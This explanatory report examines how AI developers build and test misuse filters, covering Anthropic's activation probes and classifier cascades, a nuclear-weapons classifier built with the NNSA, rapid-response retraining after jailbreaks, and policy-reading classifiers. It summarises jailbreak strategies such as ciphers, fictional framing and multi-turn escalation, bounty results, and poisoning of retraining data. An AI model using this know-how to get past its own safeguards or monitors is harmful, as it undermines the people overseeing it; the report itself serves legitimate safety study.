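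Here s_t is the score of token t, and the prompt's final score is the highest value that the average reaches. This probe did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model. Retraining only the guarded model's last layer matched a separate classifier that added about 25% to the compute, and retraining more layers brought no clear improvement. The researchers kept the actual added compute of their own methods confidential, but gave illustrative figures of 0.1% for the probe and 4.25% for the retrained layer.

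Using either detector as the first stage of a cascade cut the cost more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. Some cascades did slightly better than the largest classifier alone. The researchers think this happened because the two stages made different mistakes, so the first stage screened out many of the second stage's false alarms.

Nobody had yet attacked these detectors directly. The red teamers had written their prompts to beat other classifiers on other models, and the detectors read only requests, not answers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned that probes might do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they are inside the model that the attacker is manipulating. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the 2026 paper, says nearly the opposite, that a model's activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its answers.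 Anthropic's later red teaming doesn't settle this, because it tested a probe only in combination with a classifier.

### Training a probe to raise fewer false alarms

The probe in the 2026 paper also reads answers, so it has to classify unfinished exchanges, but its training labels apply to whole ones. Suppose two exchanges have the same harmless opening and only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training penalises the probe for rating the opening harmless in the exchange that turns harmful, and for rating it harmful in the other. This pushes the estimated probability of harm for the opening towards 50%, although nothing in it is dangerous.

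Cunningham, Wei and colleagues made two changes to deal with this. The probe's raw score for token t, called a logit, is:

z_t = W·ψ_t + b

Here ψ_t stands for the activations at that token, taken from all layers, and W and b are learned. A standard function, the sigmoid σ, turns a logit into a probability between 0 and 1. The first change, called logit smoothing, averages the last M scores:

a_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1)) / M

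The researchers used M = 16, and both much shorter and much longer windows did worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one token in a harmless answer scores 8 and the fifteen before it score −2. By itself, that token would give a probability of harm above 99.9%. The average of the sixteen scores is about −1.4, which gives a probability of about 20%. The probe therefore raises an alarm only when the evidence persists over many tokens. (In live use, the system keeps a running average instead, because then it has to store only one number.)

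The second change is a softmax-weighted loss, which gives the most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm:

L = Σ w_t·BCE(y, σ(a_t)), with the sum running over t = M, …, T

w_t = exp(a_t/τ) / Σ exp(a_k/τ), with the sum running over k = M, …, T

The symbols y and BCE mean the same as in the first-generation loss. The weights add up to 1, and τ controls how sharply they concentrate on the highest scores. The researchers set τ to 1.

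For example, three positions might have smoothed scores of −3, −3 and 3, which correspond to probabilities of harm of about 5%, 5% and 95%. If the exchange is harmful, a plain average of the three losses is 2.05, almost all of it from the low scores at the first two positions. The weighted loss is only 0.06. If the exchange is harmless, the plain average is 1.05 and the weighted loss is 3.03, because the false alarm at the third position gets nearly all the weight. The weighted loss suits a streaming classifier because one alarm is enough to stop the answer.

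The first-generation output classifier was trained on the highest score so far for the same purpose. Softmax weighting is a gentler form of this because it can spread the correction over several high-scoring tokens, and it worked better when the researchers compared the two for probes. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of successful attacks, and combining them reduced it most, to about 1.4% with all layers.

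The researchers estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion. They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose work was not in the training data. It beat the cascade's small classifier and almost matched the larger one. But it also flagged more harmless scientific requests, a problem for the users these filters already obstruct most.

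### Combining the probe with a classifier

In the final system, the probe reads every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines their logits:

z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

The earlier study had suggested including the first stage's score in the final decision. It helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On the stored attacks, combining the two worked better than combining two separate classifiers. (The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same data they used for testing, which probably makes all the combinations look slightly better than they are.)

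The table compares the four systems, with compute set at 100 for the old pair.

| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

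The last fall in compute, from 27.8 to 3.5 units, is expected given the design. The larger classifier used about 23% of the cascade's compute, or 6.4 units, when it processed 10% of traffic. At 5.5% of traffic it uses about 3.5 units, and the probe adds almost nothing.

Anthropic puts the final system's compute at roughly 1% of what Claude Opus 4 itself uses, compared with the 23.7% it published for the first generation. That comparison overstates the improvement, because the older figure was for a Sonnet model. Sonnet models use less compute than Opus 4, so the same classifier would add a larger percentage to it.

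### Where the fall in refusals came from

Anthropic also says that the final system refuses 87% less often than the original, a drop from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the table gives only 0.073% for a system with the original design. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues do not explain the gap between 0.38% and 0.073%, but the two figures measure different things.

The 0.38% figure is how much the classifiers increased the share of conversations refused. The 0.073% figure is the share of production queries that the classifiers refused in their first week. One conversation can contain many queries, so the rate per query will usually be lower than the rate per conversation.

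The classifiers also differed. The newer pair covered CBRN weapons in general, which would tend to raise refusals, but it had stricter limits on false positives. The researchers set its thresholds so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Sharma and colleagues had allowed the 0.38% version to refuse up to 5% of single-turn queries from the same collection.

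Most of the apparent fall in refusals therefore came before the redesign, from changes in measurement and tuning. The exchange classifier then roughly halved the rate. The final system has a higher rate than the exchange classifier in return for its low cost, but its 0.050% is still about a third below the old pair's 0.073%.

Anthropic's September 2025 launch announcement, *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, reports that false positives had fallen tenfold since the company first described the classifiers, and by half since the release of Opus 4 in May. A tenth of 0.38% is 0.038%, the exchange classifier's rate, and half of 0.073% is about the same. This suggests that the old pair guarded Opus 4 at its launch and that an exchange classifier had replaced it by September, though Anthropic does not say so.

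The researchers ran the final system in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, where it would have refused 0.05% of queries. The company's summary calls this the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the figure covers everything the system flagged, which may include some real attacks. A month of production traffic gives a much more precise figure than the 5,000 conversations behind the 0.38%. A rate of 0.05% would mean about 5,000 refusals a day at a service with ten million daily queries.

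### How much the red teaming can show

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and sent about 198,000 queries. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. No attack got answers to all eight questions that were even half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe this as the strongest robustness of the four systems, but a single vulnerability is weak evidence for that ranking. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 queries would have revealed 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none nearly half the time. There is better evidence that all the newer systems improve on the old pair. The newer systems had a combined eight vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old pair.

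The conditions also changed between campaigns. The old pair guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the exchange classifier and the cascade guarded Opus 4, and the final system guarded Sonnet 4.5. The researchers think the difference between the first two models matters little, because robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. Starting with the cascade, they replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the grading criteria and the old questions for practice. They raised the top reward to $35,000 but paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions.

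These changes affect the results in different directions. Practice questions and larger prizes should help attackers, while lower pay for partial success may have discouraged participants from reporting attacks that answered six or seven questions. Participants also no longer used up credits for access, so they may have sent more queries per serious attempt, which would lower the rate per thousand queries without making the system safer. In the final campaign they averaged about 114 queries an hour, so some were probably using scripts.

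Anthropic says that no red teamer has found a universal jailbreak for the final system, where "universal" means getting answers to all eight questions. As in the first bounty, this is stricter than the paper's own definition, which requires answers to only a majority. The one high-risk vulnerability may meet the paper's definition, since it yielded answers to more than five questions.

The bounty also missed attacks that other people could find. No attack on the two-stage cascade in the bounty answered all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model. But Cunningham, Wei and colleagues say in a footnote that expert red teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The paper reports no comparable expert attack on the final system, so that system's clean record comes from the same kind of test that the cascade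 had passed.

*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute each evaluated several versions of Anthropic's classifiers on models such as Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment. The footnote does not name the people who broke the cascade.

### From a deployable filter to a cheap one

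Sharma and colleagues announced the version with 0.38% extra refusals on 3 February 2025, and the shadow deployment of the final system ended on 1 January 2026. It therefore took about eleven months to get from a filter that looked practical to one that needed little extra compute, or just over seven months counting from the release of Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, when customers first used the classifiers. Both figures include more than engineering time, because newer base models became available and the researchers ran several bounties during the period. The end point is also uncertain, because a shadow deployment measures a filter's performance before the filter protects anyone.

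Anthropic released Opus 4 with the earlier, compute-heavy classifiers and reduced their compute use and refusals while they were deployed. A developer facing an urgent hazard can do the same if it can afford the compute and its customers will tolerate the refusals.

Much of this work could be reused for another hazard. The exchange design, the cascade, the method for training probes and the software for generating data do not depend on the subject. Sharma and colleagues point out that labelled data from a constitution can train different kinds of safeguard, including probes. The probe in the 2026 paper needed only about a quarter of the training data, and the researchers could train several variants at once on the same activations. A second hazard would still need its own constitution, thresholds, test questions, red teaming and trial on live traffic, and its filter would add more refusals.

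The probe also ties part of the safeguard to one model, because it reads that model's activations. The developer has to retrain the probe and reset its threshold for each new model, whereas a separate classifier reads only text and can guard a new model without retraining.

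## The nuclear-weapons classifier built with the US government

On 21 August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier that identifies conversations about developing nuclear weapons. It built the classifier with the US Department of Energy's national laboratories and the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the country's nuclear stockpile. Anthropic could write its own constitution for biological and chemical weapons with help from consultants and treaty lists, but the people who know which nuclear questions are dangerous work under secrecy laws and cannot simply send a company what they know.

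| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | The NNSA begins red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet |
| By November 2024 | The pilot programme extends to Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| About April 2025 | After a year of red teaming, the two sides start work on safeguards |
| About April 2025 or later | The NNSA gives Anthropic a list of risk indicators |
| Between then and August 2025 | Anthropic builds the classifier, tests it on synthetic prompts and revises it with the NNSA |
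| Before 21 August 2025, possibly by June | The classifier starts running on part of Claude's traffic |

### From testing a model to building a filter

The partnership began with tests of what nuclear information Claude could provide. Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed the tests were the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The company prepared Claude for government use through an existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, and did not disclose the results.

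Government staff attacked the model themselves because information about nuclear weapons is so sensitive, according to Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025). The NNSA adapted the methods Anthropic had described for identifying and reducing risks from other CBRN weapons. The government was still developing its own ability to test models at the time. In October 2024, six months after the NNSA had started work on Claude, President Biden's *Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* gave the Department of Energy 120 days to seek to develop this ability, mainly through the NNSA.

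Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the main account of the project, says the two sides began developing safeguards together after a year of red teaming. The date of the indicator list is less certain. Anthropic says only that the red teaming informed it, while Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) says the NNSA developed it during the year of tests. The NNSA may therefore have been well into drafting the list by April 2025.

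Anthropic doesn't give a date for the first deployment either, but it mentions that "recent events in the Middle East" set off false alarms. The most likely candidate is the war of June 2025, in which Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. If so, the classifier was running on real conversations about two months after the joint work on safeguards began.

### Writing down a secret without revealing it

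American law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even if they never had access to government files. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?*, about how this rule might apply to AI, describes John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute.

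The rule makes it hard for a developer to build this kind of classifier without the government. Anthropic could have hired physicists to write a constitution from textbooks, but the more accurately they described the dangerous steps, the more likely the document itself would have become secret. The training data might raise the same problem, because it might be illegal to share a correct answer about weapon design that was written as an example for the classifier.

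The NNSA wrote a list of indicators at a classification level low enough to share with Anthropic's staff. The indicators were meant to separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams then turned the list into a classifier.

Suppose the agency knows, but must keep secret, that one manufacturing step defeats most amateurs. It can list twenty topics that include the step and tell the company to flag users who ask about any of them in exact detail. The company then knows what to flag but not which topic matters most. The classifier has to treat all twenty alike, so it flags more harmless conversations than it would if the company knew the secret. If the agency leaves the step out because it decides that even this list reveals too much, the classifier may miss the conversations that matter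 most.

Checking the classifier was difficult because the NNSA could not share its secrets or Anthropic its users' conversations. They used synthetic data, as Anthropic does when it trains classifiers from written rules, but here they used it because both sides could look at it. The NNSA supplied example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, some worrying and some harmless. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked that the scores matched the intended labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

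This arrangement does not help with hard cases in real traffic. When the classifier flags a conversation, Anthropic's staff have to decide whether it is dangerous, and they may lack the secret knowledge that would settle the question. That could matter a great deal if the user is an engineer with an unusual question about metals, though it matters little if the user is asking about the news.

### A perfect score on about 85 harmless prompts

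In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* puts the size of the test set at more than 300 prompts, and an Anthropic spokesperson told it that the company had generated them, rather than taking them from users' conversations, to protect privacy. (Axios at first reported the remaining 5.2% as harmless conversations that the classifier had flagged. It later corrected this, since they were harmful ones that the classifier had missed.)

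These percentages also reveal roughly how many of the prompts were harmful. Since there were no false alarms, every mistake was a missed harmful prompt. If h is the harmful share of the test set, then:

h × 5.2% = 3.8%

This implies that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. The set had slightly more than 300 prompts, so about 230 were harmful and about 85 were harmless.

Eighty-five harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless nuclear conversations would still make no mistakes on 85 of them about 43% of the time, and one that wrongly flagged 3.5% would do so about 5% of the time. Anthropic wrote that the result suggested the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, which is more than a test of this size can support.

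The 96% accuracy in the announcement is an even poorer guide to how the classifier performs in ordinary use. Nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful, but almost all real conversations are harmless, so a classifier that never flagged anything would be more than 96% accurate on real traffic.

The test may also have been too easy. Anthropic wrote the prompts from the NNSA's examples and used the NNSA's feedback on the results to refine the classifier. It does not say whether the published figures come from prompts it had not used to refine the classifier. Anthropic says the synthetic prompts were clear examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, and that real traffic turned out to be more complex.

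### False alarms from the news

Anthropic ran the classifier on some of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A test set written before the events could hardly have included such conversations.

A second tool, hierarchical summarisation, caught these mistakes. It reviews many flagged conversations together, and with that context it correctly identified the misflagged ones as discussions of current events. A conversation about bombs and enrichment plants may look suspicious by itself, but presumably looks much less so beside many others about the same news story.

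The correction was possible because the classifier was used for monitoring. Anthropic does not say that it blocked any answers. If it only monitored, a false alarm led to a second review, and the user may never have noticed. A classifier that stops an answer partway has no time to compare it with other people's conversations. The nuclear classifier could therefore be deployed while making more mistakes than Claude Opus 4's biology classifiers, which did block answers, so its development time is a poor guide to how long a blocking filter for nuclear weapons would take.

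Anthropic's evidence that the classifier catches real misuse comes from an accidental test. Some of its red teamers, who did not know the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately worrying prompts, and the classifier flagged them. This shows that it works outside the synthetic test set. But the test provides little evidence about jailbreaks, because the red teamers could not have been trying to evade a classifier they did not know about. Anthropic judged that the classifier performed well, but published no bounty results for it and no rates for real traffic.

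### Where the sixteen months went

Red teaming took about twelve of the sixteen months between the start of the partnership and the announcement. Everything else took at most about four months, including handing over the indicators, building the classifier, at least two rounds of checking with the NNSA and the first deployment. Machine learning therefore probably took no more than a quarter of the total. It may have taken much less, because Anthropic already knew how to build classifiers and must have spent part of the four months waiting for the NNSA's review.

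Anthropic says the hardest part was bridging the gap between a security agency and a private company, and that it "wasn't technical". Anthropic was promoting such partnerships when it wrote this, but the dates are consistent with the claim.

During the first year, the NNSA's staff were also learning how the models answered nuclear questions, which they had to know before they could tell which conversations to worry about. Only part of that year should therefore be counted as time spent on trust and clearance. Some trust-building must also have come before April 2024, since the two sides had to agree on terms before any testing could start. Neither has published how long that took.

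The lead time also depends on when Anthropic decided to build a filter. If it decided in about April 2025, the lead time was four months or less. If it wanted a filter from the beginning, sixteen months is a better estimate, because the red teaming produced the indicators. Sixteen months is probably also more realistic for a developer without a government partnership.

A second company might be faster, since the NNSA has already written the list. Anthropic said that it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. The software may be easy to implement, but Anthropic's blueprint has each developer work with the NNSA, whose capacity is limited. The Department of Energy's *AI: Strengthening National Security at DOE* says that the department, through the NNSA, leads the government's testing of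 frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk. In December 2025, the government began investing $28.4 million in the NNSA's technology, partly because the agency's limited AI infrastructure prevented it from evaluating models quickly, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure*. The money also pays for wildfire tracking and radiation assessment. In July 2026, ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* reported a bill that would direct the agency to set up a programme for evaluating nuclear risks from AI.

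Relying on one government agency also exposes the work to politics. In February 2026, President Trump wrote that most agencies must immediately stop using Anthropic's AI, after the company refused to give way over mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones, according to Associated Press' *What to know about the clash between the Pentagon and Anthropic* (2026). An agency that may not use Claude would have difficulty testing it, even though the dispute was not about safety testing. Some cooperation continued, and by June Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had used the company's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in classified government systems, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

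### Why cyber and biology may not follow

Several features of nuclear weapons made the task easier once the NNSA agreed to help. A single agency had the knowledge and authority to say what was dangerous, so Anthropic did not have to reconcile experts who disagreed. Few people talk to Claude about nuclear technology, so even a fairly high rate of false alarms on that subject affects only a tiny part of total traffic. Most students of reactor physics can also learn what they need without asking how to build a bomb.

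A missed conversation probably matters less, too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*, based on 2025 workshops with nuclear security experts, argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting nuclear material, not knowledge. It adds that biology and cybersecurity lack comparable physical barriers.

The experts in those workshops avoided the problem of secrecy by considering how someone might steal nuclear material or sabotage a power station, instead of weapon design. But this made the hazard harder to define. An attacker planning a break-in might ask about guards' routines, computer networks or ways to deceive staff, which are questions that apply to any critical site. The Frontier Model Forum notes that knowledge that is harmful in itself is difficult to identify in this area, unlike in biology or chemistry. A list of indicators for weapons development would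 probably miss most such questions.

All of cybersecurity has this difficulty. A defender who wants to repair a program and an attacker who wants to break into it may use the same words to ask a model to find the program's flaws. In June 2026, after a government order led Anthropic to disable its newest models, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders objected that this took away some of the best tools for defence. Many of them regularly used AI models for security audits and training, the Associated Press reports. No agency could list topics that separate defenders from attackers, because both ask about the same ones. Any indicators would have to concern something else, such as who owns the system under attack, which the conversation may not reveal.

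In biology, the overlap is smaller but still large. In one of the tests Anthropic uses to track its models' biological knowledge, the models have to solve common problems in virology laboratories, a skill vaccine researchers also need. Knowing that the user is a real scientist doesn't help much either. In September 2026, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, Anthropic said it had shut down multiple potential efforts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons.

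Biology also has no single authority like the NNSA. When Anthropic had experts red team Claude 3.7 Sonnet's knowledge of biological weapons, some saw improvements in certain aspects of weaponisation, while others thought the model's plans contained too many critical mistakes to succeed. A developer can consult such experts without waiting a year for access to a secret facility, so it can probably write a first constitution sooner. But it then has to decide for itself which experts to believe, and spend longer finding a threshold that working biologists can tolerate.

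## Fast methods: learning from a few attacks and reading a written policy

Two methods could shorten the work of building a filter. In rapid response, the developer retrains an existing filter after seeing one or a few successful jailbreaks. With a policy-reading classifier, the developer gives a general classifier a written policy along with each text to judge, so it needs no training for the particular hazard.

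How much time either method saves depends on whether the developer faces a new attack, meaning a new way to disguise requests it already wants to block, or a new hazard, meaning a subject for which it has not yet worked out what to block. Researchers designed rapid response for new attacks. Policy-reading classifiers can in principle cover new hazards, but there is little evidence that they can do so against determined attackers.

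### Learning from one jailbreak

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, November 2024) proposed the first method after attackers had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of their release. It suggested that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each whole family of attacks after seeing a few examples, instead of looking for a filter that withstands every attack.

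The main step is jailbreak proliferation, in which a language model writes variants of an observed attack. The model summarises how the attack works, then uses the same trick to make a different request. If the original hid a question about bombs in a film script, a variant might use another script to hide a question about hacking. The researchers had the model make 1,000 attempts for each attack strategy, so even a single example could produce a sizeable training set.

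Their benchmark simulates six attack strategies. In one, an attacking model keeps rewriting a request until it works. The others hide the request in a text or program to be completed, tell the target model to add a warning instead of refusing, fill the prompt with examples of compliance, approach the subject gradually over several turns, or use a cipher. The researchers give the defender examples of each strategy in one form, then test the filter on that form and on an altered one. For ciphers, the examples use the Caesar cipher or number codes for letters, and the altered form uses Morse code. The examples and the two tests use separate sets of 100 harmful requests, so a filter cannot pass by memorising the requests.

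The researchers used Llama Guard 2, a small classifier that screens requests, to guard three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. They compared five ways of using the attacks.

| Method | What the defender does with the observed and generated attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | Retrains the input classifier on them | Best on both familiar and altered attacks, with the smallest rise in refusals |
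| Regex | Has a language model write text patterns, then blocks any request that matches one | Strong on familiar attacks, much weaker on altered ones |
| Embedding | Converts requests into numbers that represent their meaning and fits a simple statistical model | Also much weaker on altered attacks |
| Guard few-shot | Puts the five most similar known attacks into the classifier's prompt | Lost less of its effect on altered attacks than regex or embedding |
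| Defence prompt | Adds a short reminder to the user's request before the guarded model reads it | Sometimes better on altered attacks, but gained little from extra variants |

After one example of each attack strategy, guard fine-tuning cut the success rate of familiar attacks by a factor of more than 240 and of altered attacks by a factor of more than 15. Out of every 1,000 attacks of each type that had succeeded before, about 4 familiar attacks and 64 altered ones would still succeed.

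Most of this improvement came from the generated variants. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the observed examples alone, 12% of attacks still succeeded, averaged over both forms. With the full set of variants, about 1.3% succeeded. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped, but less consistently.

If each attempt had an independent 1.3% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 73% chance of getting at least one answer. One answer is far less useful than a universal jailbreak, but the attacker learns from it which disguise to develop further.

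Refusals of harmless queries rose only slightly in the test on WildChat conversations. After retraining, the researchers had reset the classifier's threshold so that the system refused the same share of its training queries as before. Peng and colleagues caution that the increase may be small partly because the harmless training examples also came from WildChat, which Llama Guard had probably not been trained on. The benchmark also doesn't separately test queries from specialists, who tend to suffer most from wrongful blocks.

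"Rapid" here means that few examples are needed. The benchmark does not measure hours or days, and it starts after the developer has confirmed a jailbreak. Finding one may take much longer than retraining.

### Rapid response in use

Anthropic included rapid response in the safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Such repairs have continued, including a patch to Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026. The benchmark covers retraining, the quickest part of a repair. Retraining takes Anthropic less than an hour, but a whole repair ordinarily takes one to ten days.

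A repair within ten days is useful against an attacker who needs weeks of help, but not against one who needs a single answer. Peng and colleagues also warn against relying on rapid response alone where one harmful output could directly cause great damage. They think it works better if people first use a new jailbreak for minor mischief, which gives the developer a chance to notice it. An attacker who keeps a jailbreak secret until they need it for something serious would not give the developer that chance.

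Some attacks also exploit the safeguard's design, and more training examples may not be enough to stop them. Anthropic's original output classifier never received the user's request, so it could not have learned to recognise disguised answers that made sense only alongside that request, however many generated variants it was trained on. Anthropic had to replace it with the exchange classifier.

Learning automatically from attacks has another weakness, because the attackers supply part of the training data. *Rapid Poison* (2026) shows that a small amount of bad data can make the retrained filter block chosen kinds of harmless request or let real jailbreaks through. Peng and colleagues had warned that attackers who knew the method might exploit it. A developer can reduce the risk by inspecting new data before training, but this takes up time that the method was meant to save.

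Bad examples can also get into the training set by accident. In one case, the model was supposed to write a disguised request for a bomb made from household items, but it wrote a request for a device, made from the same kind of items, to warn a community of emergencies. If such a request is labelled as an attack, it may teach the filter to block harmless questions. For machine-made attacks, Sharma and colleagues recommend keeping only those that get a harmful answer from an unguarded model. This check would probably remove the request.

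### Giving the classifier a policy to read

A conventional classifier learns to imitate the labels that people give to thousands of examples under a policy, but it never receives the policy itself. If the policy changes, the developer has to label or generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two models that take a written policy and a text, reason about whether the text breaks the policy, and give a verdict. The developer can check the verdict against the reasoning, and can change what the model flags by editing the policy. OpenAI recommends this approach when a harm is new or changing, when a subject is too subtle for small classifiers, or when there are too few examples to train on. It released the models for anyone to download in October 2025, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters.

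The models do need training, but only once. OpenAI first developed the approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts. The tool learned to apply policies in general, so OpenAI can now change its policies in production faster than it could retrain a classifier.

OpenAI uses this flexibility when it releases models. It often starts with strict policies and a lot of compute for Safety Reasoner, then adjusts the policies as it learns what the risks are in practice. In some launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute, which adds about 19% to the compute used for everything else. This is in the same range as the 23.7% that Anthropic estimated for its first practical constitutional classifiers, though the two companies measured different things. To limit the compute needed, OpenAI has small classifiers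 select conversations on sensitive subjects and uses Safety Reasoner only on those. It sometimes also runs Safety Reasoner in the background so that users do not have to wait.

OpenAI extended the downloadable models to teen safety by publishing only policies (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026). Each policy is a prompt that a developer can give to the model. Someone still has to write such prompts well, and OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* advises on their wording and length. For a weapons hazard, the writer would also need to know which information is dangerous.

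### Where trained classifiers still do better

OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, and that training one may be worth the time for more complex risks. It adds that running the model's reasoning on every text is slow and expensive. The company's published results include no conventionally trained classifier, so they do not show how much better one can perform.

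In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic compared their trained chemical-weapons classifiers with three versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had no such training, only instructions. The first version gave its verdict immediately, the second reasoned before answering, and the third also received 32 labelled examples. The trained classifiers, built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, stopped more jailbreaks than any of the three, refused less ordinary traffic and cost less.

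The cost estimate shows why a smaller model matters. The average request in the researchers' sample had N = 19,323 tokens, and the average answer had M = 607. If the input and output classifiers are both prompted versions of the guarded model, and p_in and p_out are the prices of a token read and a token written, the extra cost is about:

(N + M)·p_in / (N·p_in + M·p_out)

If writing a token costs five times as much as reading one, this comes to 89%. Reasoning adds about 483 written tokens per exchange, which brings the total to roughly 100%. The trained classifiers read the same number of tokens, so they cost less than the version that answers immediately almost entirely because they use a smaller, cheaper model. With training, the small model also did the work better than a larger model given only instructions.

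Putting labelled examples in the prompt is a compromise between writing instructions and training a classifier. Sharma and colleagues chose examples that the prompted classifier had misjudged, and it generally improved as they added more. But each example makes the prompt longer, and even the improved version did not match the smaller trained classifier.

This comparison only partly tests policy reading as OpenAI practises it. The prompt described the forbidden content in a sentence or two and left out the constitution's long list of harmless topics. It also told the classifier to flag anything unintelligible and to err on the side of caution, which probably increased refusals. The trained input classifier received the same prompt, so its advantage must have come from training. A longer policy and a model trained to apply policies might have narrowed the difference.

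### How reliably models apply a policy

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which a model had to judge each text under several policies at once. An answer counted only if the model was right about every policy. The larger downloadable model, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, scored 46.3%. The general model OpenAI built it from scored 32.5%, and Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%.

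These scores understate how accurately a model judges each policy. In a hypothetical test with five policies per text, a model that judged each policy correctly 86% of the time, independently of the others, would get all five right only 47% of the time. Even so, 86% would be far too low for a filter that has to pass almost all harmless traffic.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) is an outside test of the same skill, with 1,000 conversations and 3,000 policies. The model has to name every rule that a conversation breaks and no others. The best of the 15 systems tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did so in 54.0% of cases when it could judge each rule separately. When rules could also create exceptions to other rules or make them stricter, its score fell to 35.3%. When the researchers rewrote the policies using invented concepts, it fell to 12.9%.

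A filter has an easier task, because it only has to decide whether to block. If a model confuses two forbidden categories, it still blocks the request. The policies averaged about 21 rules, so a model that was right about each rule 97% of the time would name the exact set in only about half of cases. However, the drop across the three levels is a reason for caution about new hazards. The invented concepts prevented models from relying on what they had learned about safety, as an unfamiliar hazard would. Most real hazards will be less strange, since a model asked to watch for a new biological threat has already learned a lot of biology. Zhang and colleagues also found that organising the policy more clearly improved results, so better writing can solve part of the problem.

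An attacker may also try to manipulate a policy-reading classifier through the text it judges. In the rapid response benchmark, one attack got past Llama Guard by stating in its messages that they were safe. OpenAI found that gpt-oss-safeguard was generally worse than the original models at following a developer's instructions when a user's message contradicted them. The larger model resisted 73% of attempts to hijack it, compared with 78% for the original. OpenAI says this matters less because the models are for internal use, not for chatting with customers, but a filter still has to read what attackers write. OpenAI ran these tests in a chat setting, so they are only indirect evidence of how well the models work as classifiers.

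### New attacks and new hazards

The experiments differ in whether they tested an unfamiliar attack, an unfamiliar hazard or both.

| Experiment | New attack? | New hazard? |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid response benchmark | Yes | No, the requests concerned familiar crimes such as hacking and identity theft |
| *Rapid Poison* | Yes, aimed at the retraining process | No |
| Prompted chemical-weapons classifiers | Yes, including disguises absent from the trained classifiers' data | Partly, since they had no special training but Claude already knew chemistry |
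| OpenAI's policy tests | No | Unclear, since OpenAI does not say whether the models had seen the same policies in training |
| *SafePyramid*, hardest level | No | Yes, but a fictional one |

None of these experiments tested a filter against determined human attackers on a real hazard that was new to the filter. The strongest result, the 240-fold cut, comes from the case where the developer has the least work left to do.

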